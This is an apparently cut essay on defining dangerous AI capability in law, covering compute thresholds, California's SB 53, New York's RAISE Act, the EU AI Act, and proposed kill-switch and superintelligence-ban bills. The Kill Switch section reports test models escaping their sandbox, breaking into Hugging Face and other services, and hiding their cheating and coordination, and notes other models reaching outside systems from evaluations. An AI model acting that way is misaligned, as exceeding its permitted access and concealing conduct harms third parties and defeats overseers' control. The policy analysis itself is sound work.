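# Defining Dangerous AI Capability in Law: Activity-Based and Assessment-Based Definitions

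## What a legal definition of dangerous capability must do

Governments have begun to regulate the most advanced artificial intelligence models separately from other AI. They are concerned that a capable enough model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control. Such a law attaches duties, such as reporting to a government or testing before release, to only some models, so its drafters have to define which models it covers. They can do this in two main ways. They can name an activity or a measurable quantity, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, and attach the duties to that. Or they can appoint a body to examine particular models and decide which are dangerous.

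These models are usually called "frontier models", but each law has its own category and often its own name. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used "dual-use foundation models", and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats these phrases as attempts to solve the same problem but warns that they are not synonyms.

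### Models, systems and computation

A model in the narrow sense is a set of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture that determines how they combine. A system is the model plus everything a person needs to use it, including an interface for inputs and outputs. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposed this division after a review of academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. The review found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, so a legislature that wants to put duties on model developers has fewer definitions to borrow from. The distinction has already mattered in a Chinese court, which convicted the developers of the application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developer of the system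 and not with the underlying model, because components of the system had elicited the behaviour.

A system's dangerous capabilities depend especially on its harness, or scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey of the evidence on advanced AI, lists scaffolding among the techniques that improve performance after training without changing the underlying model. Two companies can therefore run models with identical parameters and have systems of quite different ability.

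Computation also comes in two kinds. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Inference compute is what the trained model uses to answer a query or carry out a task. The two can partly substitute for each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines inference-time scaling as improving a system's capabilities by giving it more computational resources at the point of use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, finds that recent proposals share the premise that capability is becoming less closely tied to compute at this stage. It concludes that existing compute governance covers training thoroughly but inference only in passing.

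### Capability, propensity, risk and harm

A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, including the harness, the inference compute, the user's skill, and whether safeguards such as refusals and access limits are active. Propensity is what the system tends to do. A model that could write working attack code but almost always refuses has the capability but a low propensity to use it, and someone who gets around the refusals can use that capability.

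Harm is an injury that actually occurs, while risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Risk depends on factors outside the model, such as who has access, what they want, how well their targets can defend themselves, and what other technology is available. The 2026 safety report uses "marginal risk" for the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A very capable model may therefore add little risk if equally capable models are already available.

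Lawmakers can draw their line at several points along this sequence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes thresholds based on compute, on model capabilities and on risk itself. It uses "risk thresholds" only for those that refer to the likelihood and severity of harm, which the AI Act's "risk categories" do not. The Institute for Law & AI paper describes compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. A proxy here is a measurable quantity that a law uses in place of what it aims to address. Definitions closer to risk fit the law's purpose better but are harder to apply because they require more difficult measurements. FLOP can be counted, but capabilities have to be tested, and the 2025 safety report cautions that it is particularly hard to establish that a capability is absent, since what a system does depends partly on how skilfully someone prompts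 it. For risk, the institute's paper says the science of rigorous safety evaluation is still in its infancy.

### Why a duty needs a definition

Companies can comply with a duty, and officials can enforce it, only if both can tell which models it covers. If the scope is unclear, some companies will do more than the law requires out of caution, others will mistakenly do too little and face penalties, and everyone will pay for litigation over what the definition means.

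Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, identifies two doctrines that make clarity a legal requirement. Under the EU's principle of legal certainty, people must be able to know precisely what obligations a rule imposes on them. Under the American vagueness doctrine, as the Supreme Court put it in 1926, a statute is invalid if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Schuett advised against defining "AI" for regulatory purposes because he found the existing definitions far too broad and too vague. He proposed that policymakers start from the specific risk they want to reduce and define the technical approaches, applications or capabilities that cause it. A law about dangerous capability does this by defining capabilities.

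Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, doubt that the model is the right thing to define. A hiring tool has one job, and an evaluator can check it against known outcomes. A general-purpose model may draft contracts, write children's stories and debug code, and these uses raise unrelated concerns. The uses share only the model's technical properties, such as size and compute, which are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and impacts instead. Their argument is strong against a single law that tries to cover every harm from general-purpose AI. It is weaker against a law with one narrow objective, such as keeping weapons expertise away from people who lack it, because the worry there is what the model enables anyone who obtains it to do. Their point about evaluation still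 applies to such a law, though. A general-purpose model has no built-in task to grade it against, so somebody has to choose the tests.

### Activity-based and assessment-based rules

An activity-based rule imposes duties based on a listed activity or a measurable input, without requiring anyone to judge how dangerous the particular model is. An assessment-based rule imposes duties based on a designated assessor's finding about the particular model under a stated standard. One statute can contain both kinds of rule, as the AI Act does.

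In these debates, "activity" can mean the developer's conduct, such as training, releasing or exporting a model, or something the model does, such as designing a pathogen or finding a flaw in software. Writers switch between the two senses. From here on, "activity" by itself means the developer's conduct, and "task" means what the model does. The exception is "activity-specific test", which means a test that classifies a model as dangerous based on its performance at one named task.

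An activity-specific test leaves the tester no judgement to make about whether a model is dangerous, though it can look like an assessment because someone has to run it. If a statute provides that any model scoring above a certain mark on a certain virology test is dangerous, the legislature has already made that judgement, and the tester only reports the score. Under an assessment-based rule, an assessor may give the same score little weight because the test was too easy or the harness too weak, and reach a conclusion on the whole of the evidence.

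### Rules and standards

This choice is a case of what legal theorists call the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, compared a police officer who may ticket drivers who exceed 55 and no others with an officer told to "ensure safe driving". The first officer only has to establish how fast the driver was going, while the second must also work out what safe driving requires on that road in that weather.

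For Schauer, a rule is an entrenched generalization, which officials apply even when it fails to serve its purpose. A speed limit is over-inclusive because it penalizes a driver doing 60 on a dry, empty highway who may endanger nobody, and under-inclusive because it permits a driver to do 50 in thick fog. An official free to apply the underlying reason directly could correct both errors, but Schauer observes that the corrections are not equivalent. Letting a guide dog into a restaurant despite a "no dogs" rule seems a more modest use of authority than stretching the rule to keep out bears and pigs. The same asymmetry arises between exempting a harmless model from a statute's list and adding a dangerous one.

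None of this makes rules a mistake. According to DeCew's review of his book on rules, Schauer holds that over- and under-inclusive rules are not defective, and that a case that does not fit raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Regulation by generalization*, go further and defend regulation by proxy. They point out that even a speed limit rests on a probabilistic inference about which driving causes harm. The United States requires travellers to declare more than $10,000 in currency at the border, although carrying it is legal, because people who carry that much are more likely than others to be laundering money. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut tuition rule that presumed certain students to be non-residents and gave them no chance to prove otherwise. But two years later it abandoned the doctrine behind that decision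 because it recognized that virtually all legislation classifies imprecisely.

So covering some harmless models is not an objection to an activity-based definition. But this defence assumes that the proxy still tracks the harm, which may stop being true as the technology changes. The defence is also easier to accept when the definition triggers a duty to file a form than when it triggers a ban.

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more effort to write, because someone has to settle their content in advance. Standards take more effort to use, because each person deciding how to act, and each adjudicator afterwards, has to work out what they require. The case for a standard therefore looks stronger for frontier models than for motorists, since millions of people drive, while only a small number of companies train frontier models, and those companies can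 afford lawyers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends that regulators begin mostly with high-level principles and move towards specific rules as understanding improves, partly on the assumption that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. But this recommendation concerns the safety measures that developers must adopt, and developers can live with uncertainty about how to comply more easily than uncertainty about whether the law applies to them at all.

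The distinction between activity-based and assessment-based definitions does not map exactly onto Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards. In Kaplow's scheme, a standard gets its content only after people have acted, as when a court decides whether a driver took reasonable care. An assessor, however, can examine a model and announce the result before release, so the developer knows its legal position about as well as it would under a rule. How far the usual complaint against standards applies to assessment therefore depends on when the assessor announces the finding.

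### Generality, stability and determinability

Definitions of either type can be compared against three requirements. The first is generality, which means that a definition should treat equally dangerous models the same way, whatever their design or equipment. If a small model with a good harness and plenty of inference compute can do everything that worries lawmakers about a large one, a general definition covers both. Any workable definition will get a few cases wrong, but one that lacks generality is worse because it gets a whole class of models wrong for a reason unrelated to danger.

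A definition is stable if it keeps giving the right answer as technology changes. American export controls in the 1990s and early 2000s defined "supercomputer" by theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon exceeded the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and eventually the measure became obsolete. According to the Institute for Law & AI paper, the controls were ineffective at best for several years afterwards.

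The third requirement, determinability, is that a developer must be able to tell, in time to comply, whether the law applies to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that the state's governor convened, calls the relevant moment "determination time". Developers can estimate training compute before training starts. They get evaluation results only once the model exists, and nobody knows its effects on the world until after deployment. A duty about how to handle training data is of little use if the developer discovers after release that it applied. The California report also considers whether outsiders can measure the quantity that a definition uses. If they can't, officials have to trust a developer's claim about its own status.

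These requirements condense six that Schuett named: a definition should avoid over-inclusiveness and under-inclusiveness, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The first two belong to generality, flexibility belongs to stability, and the other three make up determinability. Schuett also traced each to its origin, and some origins carry more legal weight than others. Precision and understandability come from legal certainty and the vagueness doctrine, and the bar on over-inclusiveness comes from the EU's principle of proportionality, but flexibility is only good legislative practice. A court may therefore void a definition for being vague, but on this account the law offers much less protection against one that becomes outdated.

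The requirements also conflict. It is easy to tell whether a system meets a numerical threshold in a statute, but such thresholds tend to go out of date. A standard such as "poses a serious risk to public safety" should remain usable for decades, but a developer halfway through a training run may have no idea whether it applies.

### Statutory and regulatory definitions

How quickly a definition can change depends on whether it is statutory or regulatory. A legislature passes a statutory definition as part of an act, while a government agency issues a regulatory definition as part of a rule, normally under authority from a statute. Statutes have more democratic legitimacy and are harder to challenge in court, but amending one takes another act. Agencies can draw on specialist staff and revise their rules more easily, though in the United States the ordinary procedure of publishing a proposal,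 taking public comments and responding to them still takes several months to several years. Many regimes use both, with a broad definition in the statute and a detailed one that the agency keeps current.

The Supreme Court made that division of labour less secure in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that courts must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency can still define a term where Congress has expressly told it to, as the Institute for Law & AI paper explains. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff, therefore overstates the change when it concludes that lawmakers can no longer leave definitions to agencies. But agencies' implied authority has weakened. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined "small electric motor" to include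 motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower was not small, but a court deferred to the department. A court today would decide for itself which reading of the statute was better. An express grant can also be too narrow. If Congress authorized an agency to update a compute threshold, the agency might still lack the power to replace compute with another measure once compute stopped tracking capability.

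## Definitions that list dangerous activities and harms

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed that October, contains an early American definition of a dangerous model. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" by five conditions. Four describe how the model is built and how widely it can be used: it is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. The fifth is that the model exhibits, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

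The order gives three examples: a model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or escape human control through deception. The words "such as" introduce these examples, so the list is open. A model that was unusually good at crashing bond markets could also have met the definition if the risk were serious enough. An open list goes out of date more slowly than a closed one, but readers have to work out what else belongs on it.

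None of the examples sets a threshold. Whether a model "substantially" lowers a barrier depends on the baseline, which could be a library, a search engine or last year's best model, and the order doesn't specify one. The phrase about easy modification is similarly unspecific. It is meant to cover a model that shows nothing alarming in the developer's tests but becomes dangerous after a user fine-tunes it, meaning trains it a little further, on virology papers, for example. But a modification that takes a specialist laboratory one afternoon may be beyond an amateur. Anyone applying the phrase would have to assume a budget, a level of skill and some access to data, and different assumptions would give different answers for the same model.

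Few people had to face these questions in practice, because the order's reporting duties were based on an interim compute threshold until the Commerce Department could set technical conditions. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms in a report on models whose weights anyone can download, while acknowledging that not all foundation models display dual-use capabilities. The report has no legal force, but by treating the terms as synonyms, an agency working under the order dropped the definition's one condition about danger. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

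### Catastrophic risk in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", and the statutory text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is much more specific than the order about the size of the harm. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's handling of a frontier model, from building and storing it to deploying it, must threaten to "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of that harm must come from a single incident. Finally, the model must do something on a closed list in that incident, which an analysis for the California State Assembly and the summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* set out between them:

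- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute then excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that a model outputs, if that information is already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm from a frontier model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that legislators added exemptions, including the one for information, late in the bill's passage.

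Some serious harms fall outside this definition. If a model helped criminals steal $5 billion from a million people in separate frauds, it would be hard to call that a single incident. Because of the condition about human oversight, the entry on cyberattacks also excludes a model that makes a hacker far more effective while the hacker directs each step. This is the most ordinary way people would use a model to commit a cyberattack. Executive Order 14110 would have covered that model, since its cyber example requires only that the model enable powerful attacks.

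New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a different term, "critical harm", which required death or serious injury for at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages. The 2026 amendments replaced that definition with one modelled on California's, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a definition of harm. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks with no casualty figure: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, and it is on neither the order's list nor California's. Signatories must assess all four risks and look for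 others.

These lists describe the harms a company has to manage, but a company can't tell from them whether its own model is dangerous. Other provisions determine which models are covered. California uses a compute threshold to identify frontier models, and the AI Act has its own test for models with systemic risk. California's definition of catastrophic risk applies later, when a large developer writes its safety framework. Each developer decides how capable a model must be to pose such a risk. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has those capabilities.

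An earlier version of SB 53 came closer to defining capability itself. It had a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities", which amendments merged into "catastrophic risk", according to the analysis for the California Legislature. This was a reasonable simplification for a transparency law. If two companies read the definition differently, they publish somewhat different frameworks, and outsiders can compare them. The same wording would cause far more difficulty in a ban or a licensing scheme, where an official would have to establish that a particular model met the definition.

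### Proving contribution and expertise

Suppose a biology graduate can't get a culture to grow, fixes the problem with a model's help, and later releases a pathogen that kills 60 people. The model contributed to those deaths, but whether it contributed materially depends on what the graduate would have done without it. He might have found the same fix in a textbook an hour later, or he might have given up.

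SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public, but only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore has a defence if the information was in a textbook, but not if the only other source was a competitor's chatbot. This differs from marginal risk, which also takes existing models into account. California's approach prevents companies from each excusing their own model by pointing to the others. It also means that a model can count as a source of catastrophic risk even if withdrawing it would make nobody safer because other models provide the same information.

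New York's original 2025 text had more detailed rules on causation. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. Judges consider similar questions in negligence cases after someone has been hurt, but a company writing a safety framework has to answer them in advance, about a hypothetical attacker.

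The most direct evidence available in advance would come from an experiment in which some novices use the model and others use only the internet to attempt a harmless substitute for making a weapon. Even if the novices with the model succeeded twice as often, someone would still have to judge whether doubling is "material", how well the substitute represents the real task, and how likely the difference is to lead to an incident with more than 50 casualties.

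"Expert-level assistance" is also ambiguous. It could mean help as good as an expert would give, which a tester would measure by comparing the model's answers with those of specialists. It could mean help that enables a novice to perform like an expert, which calls for an experiment on novices. Or it could mean help that an expert would find useful, which only experts could judge. A model might meet the first definition but not the second if it answers written questions better than most virologists but is of little use to a beginner who can't tell which step went wrong. The order's weapons example refers to non-experts, so it clearly concerns help to novices. California's phrase doesn't specify which meaning applies, which expert sets the level, or whether the help must extend to the whole project or only one difficult step. It probably refers to the quality of the help, since "expert-level"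 modifies "assistance", but a good exam score also looks most like proof under that reading.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face breach

While SB 53 has companies consider future incidents, the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the government powers after an incident has occurred. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says it would require covered companies to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

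The sponsors could point to a real case. In July OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable pre-release model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The models broke out of their isolated test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source AI. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the models also got into four other publicly available services, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that they tried to hide their cheating and coordination. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, two days before the bill was introduced, but the copy on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is stamped 13 July. The drafters had apparently settled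 their definitions before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may be why the definitions fit the case so badly.

The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions. It must operate a "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It must make "such technology" available to third parties. It must also have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

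If "such technology" means the particular system that misbehaved, the bill doesn't cover the pre-release model, because OpenAI wasn't offering it to anyone and had earned nothing from it. It doesn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol either, because that model came out in 2026 and the revenue test uses 2025 revenue. On this reading, every new model would fall outside the law until at least the January after its release, which can't be what the sponsors want from a bill about the most powerful systems. The text also supports a broader reading. The duties extend to "a covered technology" of a covered company, so perhaps a company that qualifies through its older products owes those duties for all its expensive systems, released or not. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes the narrower view that covered systems are those offered to third parties.

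A second obstacle is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses, and the Hugging Face breach began in such an exercise. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power.

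The government could reply that the test legally ended when the models got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's production servers were not part of OpenAI's controlled environment. But the same phrase also includes "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor requires to be controlled. OpenAI could say that its evaluation was still structured testing, even though it had gone badly wrong. A court might prefer the government's reading because it makes more sense of the bill's purpose, but an emergency power is of limited use if officials have to win that argument before using it.

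Even if they won it, the breach would still have to match one of four descriptions: sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or a "loss-of-control scenario". The agents' efforts to hide what they were doing fit concealment best, if what they were hiding from counts as a monitoring mechanism. Loss of control is less certain, because it requires the system to pursue a goal that its developer did not intend. OpenAI, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, said the exercise "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", so the models were doing the kind of thing OpenAI had asked for, although it had not chosen the victim.

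So whether the bill would have covered the breach depends mainly on the models' commercial status and whether someone was running a test at the time, neither of which affects what the models could do. The drafters had a good reason to exempt testing, since companies would look less hard for failures if each one they provoked counted as a federal incident. But the exemption could exclude tests that affect systems whose owners haven't agreed to take part. The bill would then cover the break-in and still exempt the laboratory exercise.

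Lieu has cited unauthorized hacks as the reason to act quickly, in an interview reported in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed* (2026). The best-known examples all began in tests. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models got from evaluation environments into other organizations' real systems, and that Meta acknowledged a similar incident after a testing misconfiguration.

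Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule every year, so it could extend them to unreleased models. It could not change the definition of "covered incident", and only Congress could narrow the exemption for testing. In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu their caucus chair, and he wanted the bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when pending bills lapse.

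### The proposed ban on superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 3 September 2026, proposes a much broader definition. The bill would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" people at mental work in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone can easily modify to do so. A system would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The modification clause closely follows Executive Order 14110.

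That wording arguably banned products already on sale. Current models match or exceed most people at translation, programming, summarizing documents and answering exam questions, and it is hard to deny that this is a broad range of tasks. The sponsors had narrowed their description by the time they formally introduced the bill. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or that has the capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity.

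The narrower version excludes today's models more convincingly, but it would still be hard to apply. To decide whether a system exceeds humans in most domains, an official needs a list of domains and a way of counting them, since medicine could be one domain or fifty. The official also needs to know which humans to use for comparison, because a system might beat the average adult at nearly everything but the best specialists at very little. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* calls superintelligence a nebulous term without a clear-cut definition, and these versions of the bill's definition do little to clarify it.

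The part about disempowering humanity avoids the counting problem but creates a worse one, because nobody can safely run the test that would settle whether a system has this capability. An official would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as hacking, persuasion, acquiring money and evading shutdown, and would need a theory of how much of each is enough, which reasonable experts disagree about widely.

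These gaps would be tolerable in a policy statement, but the bill carries up to 20 years in prison. The vagueness doctrine is strictest with criminal statutes, and a developer could fairly object that the bill doesn't make clear what it prohibits. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the prison penalty is for people who act recklessly. The bill's defenders could cite that requirement, since the Supreme Court has accepted that a mental element can make a vague law fairer. This would help in an extreme case, such as a company that ignored its own scientists' warnings that a system could overthrow the government. It would help much less when it is unclear whether a system outperforms people in most domains, because a developer can't consciously disregard a limit if nobody knows where it is.

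An advantage of this breadth is that the definition would be more likely than California's closed list to cover a future system that was dangerous in a way no legislator had imagined. The definition also doesn't depend on a particular weapon, a company's revenue or whether a model was being tested, so it would give no special treatment to the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. The proposed department, with a board of expert advisers, could make the definition's terms more specific over time, although the ban would then depend on the department's findings as much as on the statute.

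The Senate bill, S. 5493, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, both remain in committee. When Sanders and Casar introduced them, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described them as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sanders pressed for the ban again in a Senate speech after the midterms (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills in January, and President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could veto them.

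The same legislation would also pause advanced AI development until the new department had its staff and safety rules in place. The Standard reports that the House bill generally applies the pause to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust every year. This test would not require comparing a model with human beings.

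## Definitions by training compute and chip performance

Most laws that single out frontier models contain a compute threshold, like the one for the pause in the superintelligence bill. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) explains why these thresholds appeal to legislators. Training a large model requires a great deal of compute, which developers can estimate before they start and outsiders can verify afterwards. This much compute is also so expensive that a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

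### Counting the operations

Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, a token being a word or part of one. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or 10²⁶, operations. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training, so it knows in advance roughly how many operations training will take.

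An inspector can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If 25,000 of them run at 40 per cent of full speed, they perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach a total of 10²⁶ in 116 days. The two methods rely on different records, so a developer that wanted to understate its compute would have to falsify both sets.

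Pistillo and colleagues find no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. Published estimates usually include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for these later stages is below 10²⁶ if only pre-training counts, but above it under SB 53.

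### Where 10²⁶ came from

The 10²⁶ figure comes from the interim threshold in Executive Order 14110, which also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains the choice of 10²⁶ partly by the fact that the most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations or fewer. A model above the threshold would therefore be unfamiliar, though nobody had found that models become dangerous at that level.

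The margin was thin given how fast training compute was growing. Pistillo and colleagues cite research showing that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, developers would close a twofold gap in about six months. The threshold remained in use after its rationale no longer applied and the order was no longer in force. California's SB 1047 adopted it in February 2024, and after the governor vetoed that bill, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act used it too.

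| Measure | Threshold in operations | What follows from crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "high-impact capabilities" | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Status as a frontier model | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Status as a frontier model | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
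| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | A pause on development | In committee |

Unlike the American figures, the European one sets only a presumption. A provider can try to rebut it, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the figure. In California, a foundation model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities.

### A proxy for a proxy

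According to the Institute for Law & AI paper, a definition that uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, is especially likely to stop serving its purpose. The paper cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

Adding training compute makes models more capable, but unevenly. As developers add compute, data and parameters together, a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve, but its practical abilities improve less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic, and Pistillo and colleagues report that performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement. Even if they are right, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to a regulator,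 because attack code that almost works is no use to an attacker.

The risk a capability creates depends on circumstances outside the model, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. This is partly why SB 53 covers only foundation models. Without that condition, a weather model trained with enough compute would count as a frontier model, just like a model that can explain virology.

### How fast a threshold drifts

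Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better architectures, training methods and data. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer can match a 10²⁶ model with

C(t) = 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ

If the compute requirement falls by a factor of three each year, after two years it will be 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. If it falls by a factor of six each year, it will be 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold.

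Estimates of r vary widely. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to gains of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

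| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute to match a 10²⁶ model after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

Even this range probably understates the uncertainty for a law about weapons or cyberattacks. The language-model estimates are mostly based on how well models predict text, and nobody has shown that the compute needed to help with a pathogen falls at the same rate. It could fall faster if a developer trains on the right specialist data, or more slowly if the capability depends on rare knowledge that only very large models retain.

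DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, is a real example of the drift. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of the leading American models of the time.

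A fixed threshold also becomes over-inclusive as developers train models using more compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10²⁶. Many of these models will be unremarkable by then. Raising the threshold would exempt them, but it would also exempt more efficient models, so no single threshold can prevent both over-inclusion and under-inclusion.

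Kumar and Manning also consider a relative threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year in their median forecast. But a developer would need to know how much compute its most secretive competitor had used, which would remove the main advantage of a fixed threshold, that a company can apply it to itself.

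### Distillation, modification and inference

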